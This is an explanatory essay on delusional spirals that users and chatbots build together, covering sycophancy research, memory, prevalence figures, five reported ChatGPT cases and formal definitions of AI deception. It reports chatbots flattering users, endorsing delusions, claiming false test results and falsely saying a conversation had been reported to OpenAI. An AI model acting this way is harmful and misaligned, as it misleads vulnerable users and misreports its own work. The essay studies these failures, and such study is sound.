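# False beliefs that users and chatbots build together, and why models of deception do not fit them

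## What happens in a long conversation with a chatbot

Some people have come out of long conversations with an AI chatbot falsely convinced that they had made a breakthrough in mathematics, uncovered a plot or received a mission. In a number of the reported cases, neither side began with the finished belief. The user offered a hunch, the chatbot praised it and added to it, and the user built on the addition, which makes it hard to say who misled whom.

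A user and a chatbot co-construct a false belief when both contribute to its content and to the conviction behind it over many turns. A delusional spiral is a stretch of conversation in which confidence in a false belief keeps rising. How a spiral starts depends on how chatbots produce replies and how developers train them.

### Every reply depends on the transcript so far

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible word fragment (token) is to come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. The model does not change between replies and stores no record of the conversation. The conversation seems continuous to the user because the surrounding software sends the earlier messages back to the model with each new one. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*,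 Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot of this kind for 38 students at American colleges. It sent each query to OpenAI's GPT 4.1 Mini with the student's full conversation history, which averaged about 34,000 tokens after two weeks. The newest models accept more than a million tokens.

A chatbot's input includes its own earlier messages as well as the user's. If it called a formula "promising" on Monday, that word is still in the input on Tuesday, and more praise tends to be a more likely continuation than a retraction. This effect of a chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones is called chatbot self-influence. The user's position can also build up gradually. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) allows for this in its formal account, where the "prompt" may be a whole dialogue and the user's stance may emerge from several turns together. A chatbot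 can therefore end up endorsing a claim that the user never stated in any single message.

Earlier conversation makes some models agree more readily. Jain and colleagues took ten stories from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the storyteller to be in the wrong, rewrote them as requests for advice, and counted the replies that suggested no fault on the user's part. With no earlier conversation, the share of such replies ranged from 30% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Adding a student's real conversation history raised the share by 25 percentage points for Meta's Llama 4 Scout and 12 for Gemini, but by only 4 for GPT 4.1 Mini and 2 for Claude Sonnet 4. The share did not change significantly for GPT 5.1. The Llama figure is less reliable because the model produced gibberish on 38% of the histories, which the researchers excluded.

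The length of a conversation is probably not the main cause of a chatbot's agreement with the user. Jain and colleagues found that padding with unrelated conversations raised agreement for Llama and Gemini, but *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found across 14 models that long neutral analytical text lowered it slightly. Conversation that revealed a person's personality and views raised agreement, even when that person was not the current user.

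### Memory across conversations

A transcript ends when the user opens a new chat, but stored memory carries part of it over. OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT in April 2024. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the first version mostly relied on strong cues, such as a user's instruction to remember a trip. In April 2025 the company added a background process that reviews past chats and writes memories without a request from the user. From then on, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, the chatbot could draw on all of a user's past conversations. A more capable version of the process followed in 2026.

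A user who has spent a month developing a theory with a chatbot may get a poor second opinion from a new chat, because the new chat's input can include a summary of the earlier conversations. Deleting the old chat may not help either, because according to OpenAI's help pages, a saved memory can remain after the chat it came from is gone.

User profiles had larger effects than raw history on three of the models that Jain and colleagues tested. When the researchers condensed each student's history into a memory profile, agreement rose by 45 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise, and the researchers suspect that such instructions may matter more than the user's history. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured a smaller effect on a broader set of 3,298 test messages, where placing a matching profile directly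 before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) also identifies the explicit profile as the strongest driver, but only 5.5% of the sycophantic instances depended on a particular kind of profile, and most appeared with the majority of the profiles tried. Personal information seems to do more to make these models agreeable in general than to help them tailor flattery to one person.

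All of these experiments score single replies to prepared inputs. None includes a user whose next message depends on the reply, and that dependence matters most for a spiral.

### Where sycophancy comes from

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Agreeing with a user who is right is therefore not sycophancy.

The usual explanation for it is how chatbots are trained. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text, then tune it on example answers, and then adjust it using scores given to its own answers. In the common version of this last stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. They then adjust the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. If people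 tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model will tend to score those answers higher.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers, and that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal that had held sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway, partly because a small group of users had tried it and liked it. The company had also seen cases where ChatGPT's memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

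Shapira and colleagues work out when this kind of training increases sycophancy. In an idealised version of RLHF, the trained model's probability of giving reply y to conversation x is

p′(y | x) = p(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where p is the probability before this stage, r is the reward model's score, β is how hard the developers optimise, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Training in this picture invents no new replies. It multiplies the probability of the high-scoring ones. Now take a conversation in which the user holds a false belief, and let q be the chance that the untrained model endorses it. For small β, that chance changes by roughly

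β · q(1 − q) · (average score of endorsing replies − average score of correcting replies)

Endorsement becomes more common exactly when endorsing replies score higher on average. With β at 0.5 and a gap of 0.5 in the scores, a model that endorsed the belief 20% of the time would then endorse it about 24% of the time. The change is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the initial chance of endorsement, so it is close to zero when the model is already sure and largest when it is undecided. A user's untested grand theory is much closer to an open question than the capital of France is, so the same gap in scores would shift the model's answer more.

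To see how often the condition holds, the same researchers took a set of factual questions in which the user leaned towards a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with public reward models. The endorsing replies scored higher on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the best-scoring reply from a growing number of candidates made the output more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest. Human feedback can therefore increase or decrease sycophancy, although the one fully trained model in the comparison was more sycophantic overall than its predecessor.

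Raters' preference for agreement is also weaker than the standard account suggests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of human preferences and found that raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Ties were the most common result in all three, and much of the preference involved true claims. But on invalid moral and interpersonal claims, voters in Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models, favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points, while annotators in the collection with the smallest overall margin leaned slightly against it. The preference for validation was also stronger where the user showed little openness to disagreement. Even a modest, uneven bias is enough for the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe,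 which requires only a positive gap in the scores.

Sycophancy also varies by model, and recent models are less sycophantic. OpenAI claims it cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds between GPT-4o, now retired, and GPT-5, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which relays an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report. Outside researchers also found improvements in later models. Evidence from GPT-4o conversations therefore does not necessarily describe every chatbot now in use.

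### False belief, overvalued idea, delusion, psychosis

Suppose a user wrongly concludes that he has found a new law of physics. If he drops the idea when a physicist points out the error, it was only a false belief. If the idea takes over his days and he defends it far beyond what is reasonable, but can still admit that he might be wrong, psychiatrists would call it an overvalued idea. A delusion is held more firmly. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, which defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence." Psychosis is a broader condition in which delusions occur along with hallucinations, disorganised thought and speech, and trouble functioning in daily life.

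Whether a belief is a delusion depends on how the person responds to contrary evidence, and a long chat with an agreeable chatbot may contain very little of it. Rising confidence in a transcript therefore does not show whether the belief was fixed or merely unchallenged. How the user responded when a spouse or colleague objected is better evidence. Moore and colleagues use "delusional" more loosely, for individual messages that a language model marked as showing delusional thinking under their coding scheme. These labels are not diagnoses of the people who wrote the messages.

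The press's term, "AI psychosis", is too strong for many of the cases. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and his colleagues reviewed 17 cases from media reports. He told Scientific American (*Truth, Romance and the Divine*) that they found clear signs of delusional beliefs but none of the hallucinations or disordered thoughts that would point to a chronic psychotic disorder such as schizophrenia. The media reports may have left out some symptoms. Moore and colleagues instead use "AI delusions", which they consider broader because it names a symptom without specifying a diagnosis. *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI-associated delusions".

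Researchers also disagree about whether the phenomenon is new. As early as 1919, psychiatrists were describing patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them, and later patients have believed the same of radios and satellites. *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, a commentary from 2025, concludes that chatbots have most likely not produced a new diagnostic entity, though it grants that chatbots, unlike books and films, converse. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, keep a version of the label "AI psychosis" but call it a working construct that nobody has validated clinically. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, use the label for a provisional mechanism in which a user's vulnerabilities combine with the chatbot's sycophancy and false statements. Little of this rests on data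 yet. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on the subject. Six were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots on simulated users.

### How common such episodes may be

The main estimate, from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), is that about 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The Decoder calculated that this was about 560,000 people a week, based on the roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), but the company gave no new rate.

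That estimate counts possible cases, so it may include many false positives. OpenAI compares detecting them to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease and the test is right 99% of the time, then among a million people it will correctly flag 99 of the 100 who are ill and wrongly flag 9,999 who are well, so only about one flag in a hundred is right. OpenAI published no error rates for its own detection and warned that its figures might change materially as its methods improve.

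The estimate is also based on signs of an emergency, not on whether a user and chatbot have built a false belief together. It includes a person in a manic episode who uses ChatGPT for recipes, if the signs show in their messages. It may well miss a calm, well-rested user who has spent three weeks on a worthless proof, because OpenAI treats isolated delusions as a less severe signal.

A later figure comes closer. Researchers at the University of Toronto and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, used automated tools to analyze about 1.5 million Claude conversations. Futurism's *New Study Examines How Often AI Psychosis Actually Happens* reports that one conversation in 1,300 "led to" reality distortion. This overstates the result, because the researchers measured severe *potential* for distortion and did not confirm harm. One in 1,300 is about 0.08%, which can't be directly compared with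 OpenAI's 0.07% because it is a share of conversations and OpenAI's figure is a share of weekly users.

*We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the Human Line Project, a Canadian support organisation, had collected almost 450 accounts of delusional spirals by June 2026. Only about 5% of them began with somebody looking for therapy. Because people submit these accounts themselves, the collection can show that spirals happen and how some of them start, but not how often they happen.

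These numbers do not show whether chatbots cause psychosis or mania. Among hundreds of millions of users, some will be ill in any given week whatever software they use. A weekly count does not distinguish people whose delusions began in the chat from people who already had them, or from people whom the chatbot steered towards a doctor. Heavy use could also be a symptom, since somebody who is becoming manic may sleep less and type more. To estimate the chatbot's contribution, researchers would have to compare the rate of new episodes among otherwise similar people who use chatbots heavily, lightly or not at all, and they would need health records from before the use began. Even that comparison would give only an average, and would not settle which parts of a particular person's belief came from the user and which from the chatbot.

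## Five reported cases, traced by who contributed what

Journalists, doctors and lawyers have published enough about five cases to show, at least in part, what the user and the chatbot each contributed. The records vary in quality. Reporters and a former OpenAI researcher worked through Allan Brooks's complete chat history, and psychiatrists read the chat logs of a patient they call Ms. A. Eugene Torres's story comes from a newspaper report. Most public information about John Jacquez and Stein-Erik Soelberg comes from lawsuits against OpenAI, in which the plaintiffs chose which messages to quote and no court has yet tested the claims. All five people used ChatGPT, at least four of them with GPT-4o.

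### Allan Brooks

In May 2025 Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter living near Toronto, spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT. He wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. He later gave his chat history to the New York Times. Its analysis appears in full in DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. The reporters read hundreds of pages, used AI systems to search and summarise the logs, and showed parts of the transcript to outside experts.

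The conversation began with a children's video about pi. Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number, then remarked that mathematics seemed to take "a 2D approach to a 4D world". ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, sees that compliment as the turning point, because the earlier replies had been fairly straightforward and accurate. Milton (2026) reports in *Man vs. Machine* that Brooks then wondered whether numbers might change over time and acquire new properties, and ChatGPT replied that he had "pierced the veil". This was only 36 messages after his first question about pi. Brooks contributed the idea, but it was the kind of remark people make casually, and ChatGPT told him it was important.

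Accounts differ on who named the theory. The Times and Milton both credit ChatGPT with "chronoarithmics". Futurism, which describes more of the exchange, reports that Brooks's own phrase, "temporal math", was already taken, so he asked ChatGPT for help with a new name and they settled on one together. The discrepancy is small, but it shows how easily a summary can give one party sole credit for something two parties did.

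Most of the theory's expansion came from ChatGPT. It suggested trying the theory on the knapsack problem, a classic puzzle about packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited size, and guided Brooks through running code that he could not read. When he asked where else the theory might apply, it proposed cryptography. According to the Times, ChatGPT wrote real programs for this at first, and when the programs made little progress, it reported success anyway. The formulas and programs did not persuade the mathematician Terence Tao, whom the reporters consulted. He said they blurred technical terms with informal uses of the same words.

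The false success seemed to show that Brooks could break the encryption that protects banks and governments. ChatGPT told him to warn them and drafted the messages, which Brooks sent to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and several security specialists. Hardly anyone answered, and ChatGPT said this was because his findings were so serious. When Brooks wondered whether he had attracted unwelcome attention, ChatGPT replied that surveillance by at least one national security agency was "now probable". He began checking through his curtains for a black van before he went out.

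Other people contributed too. Brooks sent screenshots to four old friends, who were enthusiastic. One of them, Louis, replied, "You might be onto something!" and later told the Times that he had been a little jealous. The friends' interest encouraged Brooks while he was still looking for an outside view.

He had doubts throughout. On the first night he asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT answered, "Not even remotely crazy." When he objected that he had never finished high school, it cited Leonardo da Vinci. A week later he asked whether the chatbot was stuck in a role-playing loop and the discovery existed only inside their conversation. ChatGPT replied that he was "deep in the woods of something real". The Times counted more than 50 such requests for a reality check. Nearly all the reassurance came from one source, and each answer drew on a transcript already full of praise,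 so the repeated answers added little evidence to the first.

Brooks's older brother raised the same doubt. He thought Brooks was manic and told him to snap out of it. Brooks reported this to ChatGPT, which expressed sympathy, argued that he was not having delusions of grandeur, and offered to write a simpler version of the story for his brother. Brooks had already started to play the theory down at home, and he came to trust the chatbot more than his brother.

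Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later studied the chats in full, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly* (Nolan, 2025). He also ran OpenAI's safety tools on one conversation of more than 200 messages. Milton reports that ChatGPT agreed unwaveringly with Brooks in 86% of the messages and flattered him as unique in 91%. The tools labeled only a small part of the history, automatically, and counted agreement whether or not Brooks was right. Still, even a user who wanted to be contradicted would have found very little contradiction in that conversation.

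Brooks consulted Google's chatbot Gemini twice, and only the second attempt helped. His first prompt was leading. Gemini replied that if the theory were viable he would be a modern-day Einstein, ChatGPT agreed, and Brooks was reassured for a while. By then, at ChatGPT's prompting, he was writing to experts about a message it claimed to have decoded from deep space. He could understand why a famous astronomer might ignore him, but dozens of junior researchers ignored him as well. Michigan Public (2026) also attributes his first doubts to the lack of replies.

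On 24 May he put the matter to Gemini as a neutral hypothetical and asked how likely it was that such a discovery was wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". For about half an hour Brooks carried each chatbot's messages to the other, until ChatGPT conceded that the work was fake. (It then told him, falsely, that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI.)

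The Times attributes Gemini's verdict to its fresh start, because it received the whole scenario in one message instead of building it up over hundreds. The newspaper's own test supports this. Reporters gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts of fewer than 20 messages from Brooks's chats with ChatGPT and asked for the next reply, and both models continued much as ChatGPT had. But a fresh start was probably not enough. Brooks's first query also went to a chatbot that had played no part in the ChatGPT conversation, and that chatbot compared him to Einstein. His different wording the second time seems to have mattered too.

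Clinicians disagree about what happened to Brooks. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, replied that he had smoked for decades without trouble. The therapist he began seeing in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Both could be right, because Vasan was reading what Brooks wrote in May and the therapist met him after he had stopped believing the theory. He had dismissed his brother's objection, but he gave up the theory the day he got a detailed one from Gemini, and a fixed delusion would not normally end so quickly.

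### Ms. A

The best clinical evidence concerns Ms. A, a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that she could talk to her dead brother. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) draws on both her medical history and her chat logs. According to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, hers is probably the first case of its kind to be clinically described in a peer-reviewed journal. Ms. A worked in medicine and had never had psychosis or mania before. She had been diagnosed with depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and took an antidepressant and a prescription stimulant.

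She began using GPT-4o after what she called a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier. Among more ordinary requests, she tried to find out whether he had left behind an AI version of himself that she was "supposed to find". She spent another sleepless night on the search. She gave ChatGPT more details about him, pressed it to "unlock" information and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy".

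In this case the chatbot raised the first doubt, warning her that it could never replace her brother and that a "full consciousness download" of him was impossible. But it also gave her a long list of traces he had left online, and told her that emerging "digital resurrection tools" could let her build an AI that sounded like him. Software that imitates dead people does exist, so this was not plainly false. The chatbot had ruled out one version of her hope and offered a more plausible one. As her conviction grew, ChatGPT wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Several hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated, disorganised and convinced that ChatGPT was testing her.

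Her delusions cleared with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after a week. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. She went back to long conversations with ChatGPT, which now ran on GPT-5, and found the new model "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after losing sleep while travelling, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and had a new belief that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. This time she spent three days in hospital.

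Pierre and colleagues say that the second episode arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, and they grant that it supports a sceptical reading, in which the chatbot's role was more coincidental than causal. But the relapse tests that reading imperfectly, because the model, the medication and her sleep had all changed, and her second delusion could draw on the first. The psychiatrists are firmer about the first episode. Having read the logs, they conclude that the chatbot "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role", unlike the televisions and radios in older delusions. Amandeep Jutla, a Columbia University neuropsychiatrist who was not involved in the case, told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause.

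Ms. A's professional background makes it less likely that her false beliefs came from not understanding AI. She had worked with large language models, though never with chatbots, and her doctors say she understood well how such systems work. Pierre and colleagues suggest that seeing a chatbot as a superhuman intelligence may be a risk factor, and that better knowledge of AI may help prevent such episodes. Jutla (2026), in *AI literacy is a deflection of responsibility*, objects that knowledge did not protect this patient, and that companies encourage this view of chatbots by marketing them as near-oracles. One case can't show that education never helps, but it does show that someone who understands how these systems work can still form false beliefs while using one.

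### Eugene Torres

Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in New York, asked ChatGPT about simulation theory, the idea that some outside force is running the world as a simulation. ChatGPT told him that he was one of the "breakers", souls placed in false systems "to wake them from within". The New York Times reported his case, and the podcast Depresh Mode (2025) repeats this reply.

Torres brought up simulation theory, a general speculation already familiar from books and films. ChatGPT gave him a role in it, which turned the speculation into a belief about who he was.

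After weeks of conversation, Torres was convinced. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, a 2025 round-up of such cases, reports that in May he asked whether complete belief would let him survive something that would plainly have killed him. ChatGPT assured him that it would. According to the round-up, the delusion lifted after he asked follow-up questions. If so, a few questions ended his delusion, although fifty reality checks had failed to end Brooks's. But a one-sentence summary is weak evidence for this, and a person can stop believing in a simulation while still trusting the chatbot that told him about it.

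### John Jacquez

Jacquez, a 34-year-old from the San Francisco Bay Area, was diagnosed with schizoaffective disorder long before he used a chatbot. The disorder, which he developed after a brain injury, combines psychotic symptoms with episodes of depression or mania. He told Futurism that he had been hospitalized three times before he used ChatGPT, most recently in 2019, and that each time he had noticed his thoughts becoming delusional and sought treatment. He describes the years from 2019 to 2024 as stable. This account comes from his interview with Futurism and his lawsuit against OpenAI, which includes some transcripts. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Futurism's request for comment.

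The first idea came from him, while he was working on a book about spirituality and religion. He came to believe that he had discovered a "mathematical cosmology", and he showed it to his family and to ChatGPT. His relatives were doubtful, but ChatGPT told him he was onto something important. He gave its opinion more weight than theirs because he thought it had so much data behind it. He went into hospital in September 2024.

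He kept using ChatGPT afterwards, and by his own account he was in active psychosis by April 2025, when OpenAI released its memory update. Transcripts in the lawsuit show that within a day ChatGPT was presenting itself as a conscious spiritual being called "Amari", whom his cosmology had brought to life. Over the next few days it called him a prophet and said it loved him. Jacquez stopped sleeping, harmed himself and threatened suicide. He spent about four weeks in inpatient and intensive outpatient care.

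The timing suggests that the update contributed, since a chatbot might build a persona out of a user's own theory once that theory is part of its input. But this is a single coincidence, and Jacquez was already ill. His later messages show more clearly how ChatGPT handled warning signs. On 17 May he told it that he had seen the Virgin Mary while in hospital and short of sleep, which offered an obvious medical explanation. ChatGPT replied that the vision "was not hallucination — it was revelation". It also kept vouching for his scientific breakthroughs when he asked for reality checks. At one point he took them to the physics department at Berkeley, which threw him out.

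Neither his family nor his doctors could end the episode. According to the lawsuit, he began to have doubts in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less warm GPT-5 and he noticed the chatbot engaging with him differently. He then read about other people in similar trouble and sought help from the Human Line Project. If he remembers correctly, his earlier illness offers a rough comparison, because he used to catch his delusions early but did not when ChatGPT agreed with him. But he is suing the company, which could bias his account, and a more severe relapse could have impaired his insight even without a chatbot.

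### Stein-Erik Soelberg

In August 2025, Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology executive in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother and then himself. For months he had talked with ChatGPT about a conspiracy he believed was directed against him.

*KI-assoziierte Psychose* (Augustin, 2025), a German psychiatric article, summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting on a man who is evidently Soelberg. He had a history of harmful drinking and a past suicide attempt. His conversations with ChatGPT were unremarkable at first but became delusional within a few months. He told the chatbot that he felt watched, and it answered that he was right to feel that way. The psychiatrist Keith Sakata, who reviewed the transcripts, saw a typical course of psychosis, with persecutory and religious delusions.

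His family's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft attributes much more of the content to the chatbot. According to Futurism's *Disturbing Messages Show ChatGPT Encouraging a Murder, Lawsuit Alleges*, the family claims that ChatGPT told him he had survived ten assassination attempts, that he was "divinely protected" and that his mother was spying on him as part of the plot. In one message, ChatGPT called him a threat to "the operation you uncovered", and in another it told him that he was not crazy and that his vigilance was "fully justified".

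The chatbot wrote all the messages that Futurism quotes. Without Soelberg's messages, we cannot tell whether ChatGPT invented the ten attempts or repeated a number he had given it, or who first brought his mother into the plot. The phrase "you uncovered" suggests that he had already claimed to have found something. The full logs should settle many of these questions if they come out in court. Whoever started it, a reply that endorses a man's suspicion of the person he lives with is dangerous. No doctor, relative or second opinion ended the conversation's influence on him before the deaths.

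### How far the five cases stand for others

These cases became public because the harm was serious, because the person recovered enough to talk about it, or because somebody sued, so they are not a random sample. Reporters don't hear about users who drift into a strange theory and quietly lose interest, or who still believe it and tell nobody. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, note that most of the evidence on AI psychosis still consists of case reports, opinion pieces and simulations. They therefore used the health records of a large academic medical centre.

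The 17 press cases that Morrin and his colleagues reviewed have the same weakness. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reports that some of them moved from harmless practical use to a consuming fixation. Brooks and Jacquez fit that pattern. Brooks had used ChatGPT for recipes and for advice when his dog ate a shepherd's pie, and Jacquez had used it as a search engine. But journalists may also favour stories that begin innocently.

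The Human Line Project's collection of accounts is much larger. The project also runs a separate support group, which had more than 200 members in January 2026, according to Milton. The group's size does not show the number of cases, because many of the women in it joined to get help for a man in their lives. Brooks now works for the organisation full time and Jacquez turned to it for help, so members could have learned from one another how to describe what happened to them. This is a reason to prefer dated chat logs to recollections where the logs exist.

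In some of the group's stories, as in the Brooks case, the person let go of the belief when somebody outside the conversation examined the supposed work itself. Joe Alary, from the Toronto area, spent five months and more than $25,000 on an AI companion that had convinced him he was close to a grand unified theory of physics. A stay in a psychiatric ward did not change his mind. He gave up the belief after programmers he had hired opened his files and found only meaningless blocks of pseudo-code.

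### Which beliefs the user and chatbot produced together

Of the five cases, Brooks's is the clearest example of a belief that user and chatbot built together. Neither his first message nor ChatGPT's first reply claimed that he had broken modern encryption or was under surveillance. ChatGPT praised his remark about numbers and time, which would probably have gone no further without that praise. Their contributions were far from equal, though. ChatGPT supplied most of the technical content, along with false test results that he could not check. Brooks supplied the starting idea, asked the questions that developed the story, and acted on it.

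Torres's belief looks similar, on much thinner evidence. He raised a general idea and the chatbot made it personal.

Ms. A's case falls somewhere in between. She was short of sleep and taking a stimulant when she brought the central hope to ChatGPT and kept pushing when it resisted. ChatGPT then made the hope seem more plausible and told her she was not crazy. The same delusion later recurred with little encouragement, which suggests that her own vulnerability was a major cause, at least the second time.

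Jacquez and Soelberg look more like people who were already ill and whose illness the chatbot reinforced. Jacquez had a diagnosis, a history of delusions and a cosmology of his own before he asked ChatGPT for its opinion. Even so, the chatbot seems to have added "Amari" to that cosmology, so part of what he later believed was new. The case for prior illness is weaker for Soelberg, because heavy drinking and a suicide attempt are not in themselves signs of psychosis. It rests mainly on Sakata's reading of the transcripts and on the report that Soelberg told the chatbot he felt watched.

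The table sets the five sequences side by side. The entries for Jacquez and Soelberg include allegations.

| Case | Origin | Elaboration | Doubt | Exit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brooks | His remark about numbers and time | Mostly ChatGPT: applications, false results, danger. Friends encouraged him | Brooks, more than 50 times, and his brother. ChatGPT reassured him | Experts' silence, then a neutral question to Gemini |
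| Ms. A | Her hope that her brother had left an AI version of himself | She pressed for more. ChatGPT offered online traces and "resurrection tools" | ChatGPT at first, before it reassured her | Hospital and medication, with a relapse three months later |
| Torres | His question about simulation theory | ChatGPT cast him as a "breaker" | Torres, after weeks of conversation | His follow-up questions |
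| Jacquez | His "mathematical cosmology" | ChatGPT endorsed it and claimed to be a being it had created | His family, and his own reality checks. ChatGPT reassured him | GPT-5's different manner, press reports, a support group |
| Soelberg | Probably his feeling of being watched | ChatGPT, according to the lawsuit: assassination attempts, his mother's spying | Unclear. ChatGPT told him he was not crazy | None before the deaths |

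## What definitions of deception require, and which conditions the cases fail

Definitions of deception easily fit a bluff in poker, because the bluffer knows her hand is weak, the other players don't, and she wins the pot only if they think it is strong. Allan Brooks's three weeks of conversation with ChatGPT are harder to fit, because he supplied the first idea and the chatbot's claims depended on what he had already written. Researchers who study AI use several definitions of deception, which differ on some of the points that make such conversations unusual.

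### An invented exchange

The real conversations are too long to check message by message, so this invented example has only six messages. Maya, who bakes bread at night, tells a chatbot that her dough rises better on some nights than on others and wonders, half joking, whether it could be the moon. The chatbot calls this a perceptive question, since the moon moves the oceans and dough is full of water. Maya checks her notebook and reports that her three best batches all fell within two days of a full moon. The chatbot calls the match striking, names it the "lunar fermentation effect" and suggests that it could matter for brewing and medicine too. Maya asks if this is real or if she is getting carried away. The chatbot tells her that she has made a genuine discovery, which other bakers missed because they don't keep such careful records, and offers to help her write to a university.

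Maya believes that the moon affects her dough, but she is wrong, because its pull has no noticeable effect on a bowl of dough. She also looked up the moon's phase only for her best batches, so she never learned how many full moons came with ordinary bread. She contributed the idea and the flawed evidence for it, while the chatbot proposed a mechanism, gave it a name and called it a discovery. Suppose also that the same model would answer correctly if someone asked it neutrally, in a new chat, whether the moon affects dough.

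### Definitions that require intent

On the strictest view, deception is something one agent does to another intentionally. In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025), Zhan, Xu and colleagues quote a definition in which a deceiver tries to make a target believe something the deceiver thinks is false, or disbelieve something the deceiver thinks is true, to achieve some further goal. This requires a theory of mind, the ability to represent what somebody else believes. Zhan and colleagues argue that chatbots such as ChatGPT lack this ability, so they study them using the concept of banal deception, which doesn't require the machine to have a motive.

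Maya's exchange does not show that the chatbot meets the intentional definition. The replies could have come from a chatbot that knew the theory was false and wanted to keep her talking, or from one that had only learned to agree. Maya herself does not meet the definition, because she believes what she writes.

Maya had the idea first, but that does not rule out deception. In 1977, the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan distinguished kinds of deception by aim, effect and knowledge. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) describes logical definitions based on their work, in which a speaker can deceive by causing a listener to start or continue believing something, even by staying silent. On this account, an art dealer deceives a customer if the dealer sees that the customer already mistakes a copy for a Rembrandt and deliberately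 encourages that belief.

Francis Rhys Ward and his colleagues turned the intentional definition into something that researchers can test, by replacing inner states with behaviour. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it as three conditions. Agent S deceives agent T about a claim if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T has a false belief about the claim, and
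3. S does not believe the claim.

Belief here means roughly what philosophers call acceptance. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would have acted differently if it had observed the claim to be false. An agent intends an outcome if that outcome was its reason for choosing one policy over another, so that it would have been willing to choose the other policy if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

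Sahbane and colleagues' first example is a small war game. An agent is strong nine times out of ten and weak otherwise, and only the agent knows which. It defends or retreats, and a rival sees this choice before deciding whether to attack. The rival wants to attack only a weak agent. The agent earns 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for doing what suits its type, which for a weak agent means retreating. In the equilibrium they describe, the agent always defends and the rival attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak agent therefore gets 2 points if it defends, but only 1 if it retreats and is attacked.

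When the agent is weak, all three conditions hold. The rival holds back, as it would if it had seen strength, and would have attacked if it had seen weakness, so it falsely believes that the agent is strong. A weak agent would retreat and collect 3 points if the rival were certain to hold back anyway, so the agent defended to prevent the attack. The agent defends whether it is strong or weak, so it does not count as believing that it is strong.

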